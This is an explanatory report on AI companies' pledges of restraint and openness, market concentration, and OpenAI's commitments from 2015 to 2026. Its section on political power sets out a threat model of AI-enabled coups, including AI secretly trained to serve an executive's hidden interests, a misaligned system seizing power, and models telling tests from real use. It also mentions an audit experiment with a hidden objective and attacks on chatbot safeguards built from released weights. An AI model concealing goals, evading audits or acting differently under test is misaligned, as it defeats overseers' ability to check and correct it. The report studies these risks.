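# Industry self-restraint and openness in the development of AI

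## What AI companies promise when they promise restraint or openness

Self-restraint in the AI industry means that a company gives up speed, profit, capability or control that it could lawfully keep. Openness means letting outsiders use, study or copy what the company has built. Since OpenAI was founded in 2015, leading AI companies have promised one or the other, and often both at once. Nearly all of these promises are pledges, meaning public promises a company makes about its own conduct that no statute required at the time. Some pledges have required companies to give up a great deal and others almost nothing, and outsiders can rarely tell which from the announcement alone. Whether companies should make such promises, and how far anyone should rely on them, depends first on what these companies have that is worth giving up.

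### What a frontier developer controls

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These models can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI are American examples, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent Chinese developers.

To build a model, the developer first gathers and cleans an enormous body of text, images and other material, then runs it through a network of simple calculating units. After each error, the training program adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths, called the model weights, hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026)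 in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 30 governments and international organisations helped to guide. In post-training, the developer refines the model's behaviour with narrower datasets, human ratings and problems whose answers a computer can check. The developer then adds filters and an interface and puts the product on sale. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

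Computing power, or "compute", is the scarcest input to AI development. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, compared with 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. In a separate count, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. So when OpenAI or Anthropic offers to spread control over AI, much of that control already belongs to the companies that rent them compute.

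Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the infrastructure around it between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spending on this scale tends to reinforce itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments fund the next round of compute.

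Skilled people are expensive too. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that research staff account for 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. Companies with an existing audience can also distribute a new model at once, and OpenAI serves around one billion users. Unlike these other assets, model weights are very expensive to make but cost very little to copy. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the weights of DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model, at about 1.3 terabytes, which would fit on a portable hard drive.

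### Three kinds of promise

A company can promise to limit itself by delaying a model, capping its investors' profits or setting a ceiling on what its systems will be able to do. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend, and the security around the weights. The same day, OpenAI's leaders argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people.

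A company can also promise to share access to a model while keeping the model itself. Outsiders then use the model through a cloud service or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. This kind of promise also includes common protocols, public technical rules that let one company's AI work with another's tools. Microsoft promised access in its AI Access Principles of 2024, which offer outside developers AI models and tools on its cloud. This sharing spreads the use of AI much further than control over it. Solaiman (2023) observed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a company that decides who gets access still makes the critical decisions, and so still adds to the concentration of power.

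A company can also open its development by publishing weights, code, training data or safety findings that others can build on without asking permission. Meta did this with the weights of its Llama models. Publishing safety findings is a milder form of openness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes publishing Anthropic's safety techniques so that competitors can adopt them, as part of what he calls a "Race to the Top".

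### From closed to open

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. Solaiman, working at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, sorted the systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. The table below follows a similar seven-step scale used by Bengio and colleagues.

| Step | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
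| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Everything, including keeping the model secret | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through an app or website | Monitor use, block users, change or withdraw the model | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Build the model into their own software | The same | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also train the model further for their own needs, through the developer's service | The same | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
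| Open weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Publish updates, which users may ignore | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study how the developer trained the model | Enforce the licence where it can find a breach | BigScience's BLOOM |
| Fully open | All of this, without restrictions on use | Publish updates, which users may ignore | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

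The developer's control changes sharply at the open-weights row. Above it, every request passes through a service that the developer can supervise. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with the term "structured access" for this arrangement, in which the developer can enforce rules on use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. From open weights downwards, the model runs on other people's machines. Companies often call such releases "open source", but most publish neither the training data nor the training code, so outsiders can modify the model but can't reproduce its training.

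A developer can also release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms between releases. Staging works only if the weights don't leak early. In 2022 Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

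Not everyone can use a model that is free to download. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues separate *availability*, whether a developer has released something, from *access*, whether people can in practice use it. By their estimate, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware required at least $200,000 worth of chips for a compressed version and $300,000 for the full-precision version, before the cost of servers. Smaller models can run on a personal computer. Renting machines lowers the upfront cost of using large models, but when a company promises to put frontier AI in everybody's hands, well-funded firms and universities still get access first.

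### Why the promises can conflict

Nobody can recall released weights. A platform such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which will stop casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it, run it offline and post it elsewhere. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but after publishing the weights it can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint work of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back.

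The safeguards are also weaker. A developer may train its model to refuse to help with a weapon, but someone with the weights can train that refusal away. That person can then share the altered model with thousands of others who lack the skill to alter it themselves.

A company that promises both to publish its model weights and to hold back any model that proves dangerous can keep both promises only if it finds the danger before release. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to act on warning signs earlier than developers of closed ones. This relies heavily on testing, and Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

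Keeping the weights private also has drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot fully inspect the model, hospitals and governments must send sensitive data to somebody else's servers, and a handful of companies decide who may use the technology and for what. Solaiman put this tension between sharing power and containing harm at the core of every release decision. Release cannot be undone, which favours waiting, since a company that waits can still open the model next year. But a company can wait as long as it likes, and it keeps the power in the meantime. The section "Releasing model weights: Meta's Llama and the industry statement of July 2026" covers the long dispute over how much each side of this should count.

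A company that limits itself can also lose some of the influence it hopes to have. Amodei holds that Anthropic does more to move competitors towards safer practice when it leads the field, and he concedes that leading also speeds the field up. A delay slows the company and may make it lose the lead. Publishing safety findings avoids most of these conflicts, because a rival can adopt a better safety test while the company that devised it keeps control of its own model. That may be part of why companies so readily offer to publish such findings.

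### Five questions to ask of a pledge

The same five questions apply to every pledge, whether it concerns a delay, a protocol or a set of weights.

1. *What exactly does the company promise?* Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments that the White House began collecting in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) criticises the use of essentially the same text for all of them: the companies do different things, so some commitments made little sense for some signatories.

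2. *What does it cost?* Six weeks sounds short. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff off work at the frontier, Rojas reported. Cost is evidence that a company means what it says. It is not evidence that the sacrifice makes anyone safer.

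3. *Who can check?* Anyone can confirm that a company has published its weights, by downloading them. A delay is much harder to see from outside. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million chip-equivalents, and an observer who cannot count the chips has little hope of knowing what they are training. One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with lasting, employee-like access inside the company.

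4. *What follows a breach?* The answer may be a payment, a lost contract, a resignation or a bad week in the press. The law reaches some broken pledges, as "How a broken pledge can be enforced" explains. No penalty brings back weights that a company had promised to withhold.

5. *Who can change the promise?* Amodei describes Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary and unilateral first steps, which the company hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, the company that took them can also drop them.

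An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a developer called Corvane publishes this sentence: "We will release our most powerful models only when we are confident that they are safe." Nobody could ever catch Corvane breaking it. Now suppose that Corvane writes this:

> Until 31 December 2028, we will not give anyone outside Corvane access to a new model, or publish its weights, before Ashgrove Labs has tested it and published the results. If novices using the model score more than 10% higher on Ashgrove's bioweapons-planning test than novices using only the internet, we will not release it. If we break this promise, we will pay $200 million to a fund we do not control. We may change these terms only with Ashgrove's written consent and 90 days' public notice.

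Bengio and colleagues call a promise of this form an "if-then commitment", and the comparison between the two groups of novices an "uplift study".

| Question | Vague wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly? | "Powerful", "confident" and "safe" mean whatever Corvane decides | No outside access or published weights before a named test, and none after a failed one |
| What cost? | None that anyone could name | The time that testing takes, and all sales of a model that fails |
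| Who can check? | Only Corvane | Ashgrove sees the results, and the public can compare the dates of report and release |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | A payment of $200 million |
| Who can change it? | Corvane, at any time and in silence | Corvane and Ashgrove together, after 90 days' notice |

The second version still has weaknesses. Corvane chose Ashgrove and presumably pays it. The pledge covers one danger and leaves out cyberattacks. It also doesn't limit how Corvane uses an untested model inside the company, where the model might help build its successor. And a company may have honest reasons to prefer loose wording. A test designed in 2026 may measure the wrong thing by 2028, and Corvane would then need Ashgrove's agreement and three months to replace it.

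## The arguments about a few companies controlling AI

When a company promises to limit or share its power over AI, it concedes that this power might be a problem. Critics disagree about what the problem is. Economists worry about prices and about rivals being shut out of the market. Some AI researchers worry that a handful of people could use AI to seize control of a country, and other critics object that nobody chose these companies to decide for everyone else. A pledge may address one of these concerns without addressing another. There is also a serious argument that having fewer developers would be safer.

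### Market power

The economic argument starts from costs. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) examines the market for foundation models, the large models that other firms adapt to their own uses. Training one costs a great deal before it earns anything, while each additional answer costs very little to produce. The average cost of an answer is the training cost divided by the number of answers, plus that small amount.

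Suppose training a model costs $100 million, a little below the estimate Vipra and Korinek cite for OpenAI's GPT-4, and each answer costs one cent to produce. A developer that sells a billion answers must charge 11 cents for each to break even, while one that sells 100 billion needs to charge only 1.1 cents. The smaller firm cannot match that price without losing money, even if its model is just as good.

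Established developers have other advantages. One model can serve many industries with small changes, and the firms that moved first already have the data, chips and staff. They also keep technical details secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's size and design. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. They expect much stronger competition among less advanced models, where the necessary talent and computing power are easier to get.

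A monopolist can charge more and has less reason to improve its product. It can also extend its power into the businesses that depend on it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early access to a few partners, including Stripe, a payments company in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. A developer that withdraws access to its model could put every firm built on it out of business, and a flaw in one widely used model could cause problems in many industries at once.

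Events since 2023 have only partly confirmed this. Few companies compete at the frontier, but there is still more than one. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Chinese developers publish the weights of models that rival the best from OpenAI and Anthropic and cost far less to run. The arithmetic above also depends on answers being cheap to produce. A model that works on a task for hours uses far more computing power than one that writes a paragraph, and the larger these running costs become, the less a big customer base helps.

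Counting developers can still make the market look more open than it is, because a new start-up may depend on an established competitor for cloud services or money. The *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes how smaller AI vendors become tied to the big cloud companies. Palantir runs on Amazon's cloud, and Sagitec, which sells software for government benefits, runs on Microsoft's. Such vendors find it hard to leave and easy to adopt whatever AI model the cloud company offers next. According to the institute, big technology companies also supplied two-thirds of all investment in generative AI in 2023.

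### A concentration index, worked by hand

Competition authorities often begin with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which anyone can calculate. Take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the results. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The US antitrust agencies call a market "highly concentrated" when its score is above 1,800. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A market of equal firms scores 10,000 divided by the number of firms, so 3,000 is roughly the score for three equal firms. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader here, with 40% of the market, contributes more than half of the score. If the two smallest firms merged, their combined 30% would contribute 900 instead of 500, and the index would rise to 3,400.

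The answer depends heavily on what one counts. By Epoch AI's count, five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. If they held equal shares, about 14.2% each, they would contribute only about 1,008 points to the score. If many small owners held the rest, the total would fall well below the 1,800 line. Unequal shares would raise the score. Counting chatbot visits or sales to businesses would give different scores for the same industry.

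The index also leaves out models that nobody can buy yet. If the firm with 10% of the market privately built a model a year ahead of everyone else's, the score would stay at 3,000. Gaps between building and selling a model are normal. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it when *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cited it as an example the following April.

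The index also doesn't account for shared suppliers. If all four firms buy their chips from Nvidia, its decisions about price and allocation affect the whole market, yet the index treats the four as independent. Vipra and Korinek note that Nvidia used preferential access to its chips to build up CoreWeave, a young cloud company. Nvidia could presumably also weaken a company by restricting its access to chips.

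The index also can't distinguish a leader whose customers could easily leave from one whose customers are stuck, since both might have 40% of the market. Vipra and Korinek therefore advise regulators to make sure that newcomers can enter and compete, rather than aim for a particular number of firms.

### Political power

Davidson and colleagues worry that the leaders of an AI company, a head of state or a group of officers could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. That would be worse than high prices, a familiar problem that governments have tools to deal with. The argument that this could happen has roughly six steps.

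1. *AI overtakes the best human experts at the skills that win power*, such as weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. It would also be plentiful. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that the largest AI company of 2030 will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-equivalent workers.
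2. *Rulers stop needing people.* Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, leak or strike. Developers could train the AI systems that replace them to obey one person.
3. *Access to the best systems narrows.* Rising costs drive developers out. Inside the remaining companies, AI takes over the research, and the human researchers who used the strongest models lose their jobs or their access. A few executives may be the only people left with full use of them.
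4. *Somebody hides whom the systems serve.* A chief executive could direct the company's AI systems to train the next generation to advance that executive's interests in secret, and so on through each later generation. Auditors with weaker AI of their own might never find out.
5. *Armies and ministries adopt the systems*, partly because rival countries are doing so. If they hold back, the plotters could hack military machines or secretly build their own.
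6. *The plotters strike.* They may not need a large force. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Afterwards the new rulers could replace even their own supporters with machines.

The argument has many steps and could fail at any of them. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, and they expect armies to be cautious about automation. They also give evidence against their own claim that access will narrow. In a dataset of the most expensive models, they count four groups of developers from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty since. DeepSeek's R1 suggested that a follower could get close to the frontier with relatively little computing power.

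They expect a few developers to pull away mainly because AI progress could speed up sharply. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. Three years separated GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, from ChatGPT. If that happened, a company four months behind the leader would be too far behind to catch up.

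Davidson and colleagues think the danger comes from a company's private lead in AI and has little to do with its market share. They also warn that a single government project would raise the risk, because nobody outside it would know enough to audit it.

### Consent

Many people would object to a few companies making choices that shape how everybody else works, learns and deals with the state, even if prices stayed low and nobody plotted anything. In a democracy, people should have a say in such choices, usually through representatives they can remove. A company answers to its owners and customers, so it should not make these choices alone, even if it would make them well.

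Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) come closest to this argument in *Artificial Power*, the summary of the AI Now report. They write that AI "is predominantly used on us, not by us", often on people who cannot opt out or get a mistake corrected. For example, according to the AI Now Institute, California awarded five private vendors contracts worth nearly $236 million to overhaul its unemployment benefit system. Someone who loses their job there cannot take their claim to a competing system.

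Brennan and colleagues also argue that AI often fails at basic tasks, a claim that has quickly become outdated. But they say their objection holds whether or not the technology works. If anything, the objection grows stronger as AI improves, because employers and officials then hand it more decisions.

One defence of letting a few companies control AI is that companies often make important choices without a public vote, such as how to design a new car. But cars have to meet legal safety standards and an injured driver can sue, while many of the equivalent rules for frontier AI do not exist yet. Another defence is that around a billion people have chosen to use OpenAI's products. But in choosing to use a chatbot, they did not agree on behalf of their neighbours to whatever AI does to the labour market.

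A harder objection is that governments can be coercive too. Brennan and colleagues' starkest example of AI that violates people's rights is immigration enforcement, which states carry out. So the argument supports rules, appeals and elections more than it supports nationalisation. It also doesn't settle which decisions belong to the public. Most of what AI companies decide falls somewhere between a chatbot's tone of voice, which surely isn't a public decision, and whether to build superintelligence, which surely is.

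### The case for fewer developers

The case for having only a few companies develop AI is mostly about safety. Vipra and Korinek present it fairly, although they want the market to stay open to newcomers.

A government can watch three companies more closely than thirty. It could place inspectors in all three and learn how each works. A few companies may also race each other less than many would. Competition tempts developers to release models sooner and skimp on safety research, a pressure that "Anthropic's plan to slow the frontier" examines. Competition can also make developers more secretive. Google had long published its AI research freely, but after ChatGPT appeared it began holding papers back until it had turned the work into products.

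Fewer developers also means fewer places from which dangerous capabilities can spread. After Meta released its Llama model, researchers used the published weights to devise attacks that also got past the safeguards three other companies had built into ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

Finally, a developer with a long lead has time to be careful. One that is nine months ahead can spend six months on testing and still come first, while one that is two weeks ahead would fall well behind if it did the same. Vipra and Korinek write that a responsible monopolist would be preferable to breakneck competition, because society would have time to understand the technology and regulate it.

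Much depends on whether the leader is responsible, since it might use its lead to get further ahead. Vipra and Korinek point out that a company with monopoly profits can buy more chips and talent, and so reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and that it can lobby harder against the rules meant to restrain it. Having fewer companies also doesn't always make supervision easier. Davidson and colleagues argue that if one developer gets far enough ahead, nobody outside it, including the government, will have the expertise to check its systems.

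Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and guard its model weights better, but they still advise against one unless other dangers make it necessary. They and the defenders of a small field disagree largely about which disaster seems more likely. Each additional developer raises the risk that a careless one will cause an accident, but strong rivals also help to keep the most powerful developer from taking over.

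### Altman's warning

In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman worried both that AI might escape human control and that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling it. Wheatley reports Altman's view that alarm about the first could lead to the second, because people who feel they must protect the world become willing to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Altman's alternative was "for people to deeply control the future". Wheatley took this as almost certainly a dig at Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* also linked the remarks to Amodei, though Altman names nobody in the passages they quote.

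On 14 September Altman again raised both dangers, losing control of AI's alignment and concentrating too much power, according to Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, quotes him on "two ways AI progress could go very badly". Altman also welcomed a federal safety framework, which is hard to reconcile with Wheatley's account that in August he opposed Amodei's call for more regulation. By October he was arguing that AI's benefits justify accepting some misuse, scams and hacks, according to Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*.

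Altman had long described a different contest, between countries, for control of AI. As *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026) summarises it, either the United States and its allies build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments use it to entrench themselves. The August remarks add the danger that a few companies within the democracies, including OpenAI, could control AI.

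The warning has some merit. Davidson and colleagues, who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, expect developers to withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the public on safety grounds, and to do so for longer as safety concerns grow. In the meantime, only insiders have the best AI. Safety rules can also favor large companies. Vipra and Korinek observe that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a large company bears it more easily than a newcomer. They made this point in 2023, partly about regulation that Altman was requesting.

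Altman's position gives him an interest in the argument. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, although it has published the weights of two others. Altman's interest makes OpenAI's conduct a better guide than his interviews, though it doesn't refute the warning. "OpenAI's promises to limit itself, 2015 to 2026" covers that conduct and the principles the company adopted in 2026.

The main reply to Altman is that spreading AI development makes restraint harder. If only three companies can build a dangerous model, three decisions to hold back are enough. With twenty companies, it takes twenty. Suppose that each has a 95% chance of holding back and decides independently:

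| Developers able to build the model | Chance that all of them hold back |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95³ ≈ 86% |
| 10 | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |
| 20 | 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% |

Real companies do not decide independently. One release may push the others to follow, or one accident may frighten them all into stopping. Still, the table shows how mostly careful developers can fail to be careful as a group.

The two fears may also be less opposed than Altman implies. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to keep it in check, which would give a misaligned system an opportunity to take power itself. If so, preventing a human takeover also helps to prevent an AI takeover.

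The use of AI can also be spread without spreading the ability to build it. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing planning and strategy tools widely, giving powerful hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and putting military capabilities under several government bodies at once. Others want developers to publish their models' weights, a remedy discussed in "Releasing model weights: Meta's Llama and the industry statement of July 2026".

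### Can self-restraint answer the critics?

Self-restraint does little to limit market power. A company can promise fair prices or cap its investors' profits, and Altman once promised that OpenAI would not compete with its own customers, but such promises don't change the costs that favour large firms. A leader that slows down does give its rivals a chance to catch up, but if several leaders agree to slow down together, they begin to look like a cartel. Vipra and Korinek note that companies that agreed to reduce environmental harm sometimes ran into trouble with competition law, and they ask regulators to state clearly which safety agreements are allowed.

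Self-restraint can do more to prevent a seizure of power. A developer could log what its executives do with the strongest models, divide each stage of training among separate teams and open its systems to outside auditors. The value of an audit depends heavily on how much the auditors can see. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marks and others gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. A pledge to "work with independent auditors" may therefore achieve very little if it doesn't include access to the training data.

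The demand for consent is the hardest to satisfy through self-restraint, because a company that limits itself is still deciding alone. In September 2026 Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Even if that is a good rule, OpenAI would still judge what safety requires. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of power domination. A servant with a kind master is still not free, because the master can stop being kind.

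The same complaint applies to any limit that a company can withdraw. Davidson and colleagues concede much of this, writing that company policies are easier to adopt than laws but also easier to remove, and that a leader bent on seizing power might remove them first. They still defend such limits, for several reasons.

Some limits need another party's agreement to undo. A government that buys AI under a contract cannot rewrite the terms by itself, and a board or auditor that has gained real authority will probably resist losing it. Safeguards that barely slow research are also harder to abolish, because an executive cannot plausibly cite delays as a reason to remove them. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that many people would seize power only if an easy chance came up. A chief executive who never has unmonitored use of an unrestricted model may never start planning to seize power. And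 since nobody yet knows who will end up ahead, even powerful people have a reason to want limits that bind everyone.

They also point to voluntary limits that lasted. George Washington declined to seek a third term as US president, and most of his successors followed his example. The US Senate has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, although a simple majority could abolish it. Both sides can use the third-term example. The custom held for well over a century, but after Franklin Roosevelt won a third election in 1940, it took a constitutional amendment, ratified in 1951, to restore the limit. An AI company could also abandon a voluntary limit faster than a president could, because it doesn't have to face voters.

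A company therefore does the most to address its critics' concerns when it gives someone else a veto, because it then gives up some of its power instead of promising not to use it. In the invented Corvane pledge, the testing firm Ashgrove held such a veto. That would reassure people who fear Corvane's leaders, but it would do less for those who want the public to have a say, because Corvane chose Ashgrove without public input.

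## OpenAI's promises to limit itself, 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its central aim, that advanced AI should benefit humanity as a whole, has hardly changed, but OpenAI has revised many of its promises about how to pursue it, including what it would publish, how much its investors could earn and when it would stop competing with a rival.

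### The founding post

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman and other donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

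OpenAI's promise about patents was much firmer than its promise about publishing. OpenAI would either share a patent or keep it, but a laboratory can encourage its researchers to publish and still hold back its most valuable work.

The wording of the post has also changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text on the day of the launch, when it said OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website the sentence now ends "as possible", under the original date and with no note of a change. "Safely" was the only limit in that sentence on the promise to spread AI widely. Anyone who wants to hold a company to an old pledge should probably look for a copy the company doesn't control.

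### The Charter and its assist clause

By 2018 OpenAI had begun to qualify its openness. In the OpenAI Charter, issued that year, the company still said it published most of its AI research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, and sharing safety research to become more important.

OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put somebody else's interests ahead of one's own, as a trustee must do for the heirs of an estate. Humanity can't sue over a breach as an heir could, so the duty has little force unless somebody has the right to act on humanity's behalf.

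The most demanding promise in the Charter, the assist clause, concerns a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

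The clause is meant to ease the pressure to skimp on safety in a close race. If the second-place developer joins the leader, the leader can slow down without losing. By joining, OpenAI would give up its own chance of building AGI and most of the money it hoped to make.

Holding OpenAI to the clause would be very hard, however. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could answer that the rival is not careful enough to qualify, or that the rival's real chance is only 40%. It could also put its own chance at 65%, so that the rival is not ahead and the clause does not apply. Outsiders could not easily disprove any of these claims, and OpenAI's staff might sincerely believe them.

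OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This commitment to try to lead is in tension with its promise to give way to a safer leader. Even if OpenAI decided to give way, the rival would have to accept its help, and competition authorities might object to two leading developers working together.

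### The profit cap

A year later OpenAI needed far more money than its donors had planned to spend. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and it created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit.

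OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated that the cap would not affect a $10 million stake until it had returned $1 billion.

| Total return on a $10 million stake | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (10 times) | $100 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion (100 times) | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion (300 times) | $1 billion | $2 billion |
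| $10 billion (1,000 times) | $1 billion | $9 billion |

Investors and employees also signed agreements that OpenAI LP's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also repeated the idea behind the assist clause, writing that it would merge with a "value-aligned organization" even if investors got nothing.

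Hardly any investment returns a hundred times its cost, so such a cap would have almost no effect at an ordinary start-up. But OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. The cap would therefore cost investors and staff nothing if OpenAI merely did well, but an enormous amount if it built AGI. OpenAI later gave another reason for the cap in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that without one it might have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

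Later investors got different terms. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that gathers the public evidence, OpenAI negotiated the multiple with each investor, and in 2021 Altman said it was in the "single digits", apparently for new investments. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 10 times the investment would pass 60 times after ten years and 100 times after thirteen, and an investment that grew by less than 20% a year would never reach the cap.

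### What replaced the cap

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, began a review that October and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported that OpenAI decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general.

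OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

OpenAI removed the profit cap, and according to its *Our structure*, every owner now holds ordinary shares, which gain value in proportion to the company's success. The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year.

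Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit began with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. Under the old arrangement, it might have waited many years to receive any excess profit.

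Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how big OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not published the sum of all the old caps, so suppose for illustration that they would have let investors and staff take out $500 billion in total:

| Total value to share out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
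| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The warrant would narrow the gap in the bottom rows by an amount that OpenAI describes only as significant, and sales of new shares would shrink the nonprofit's 26% stake. On these figures, the nonprofit does better if OpenAI becomes a large, fairly ordinary company, and much worse if OpenAI achieves its founders' goal.

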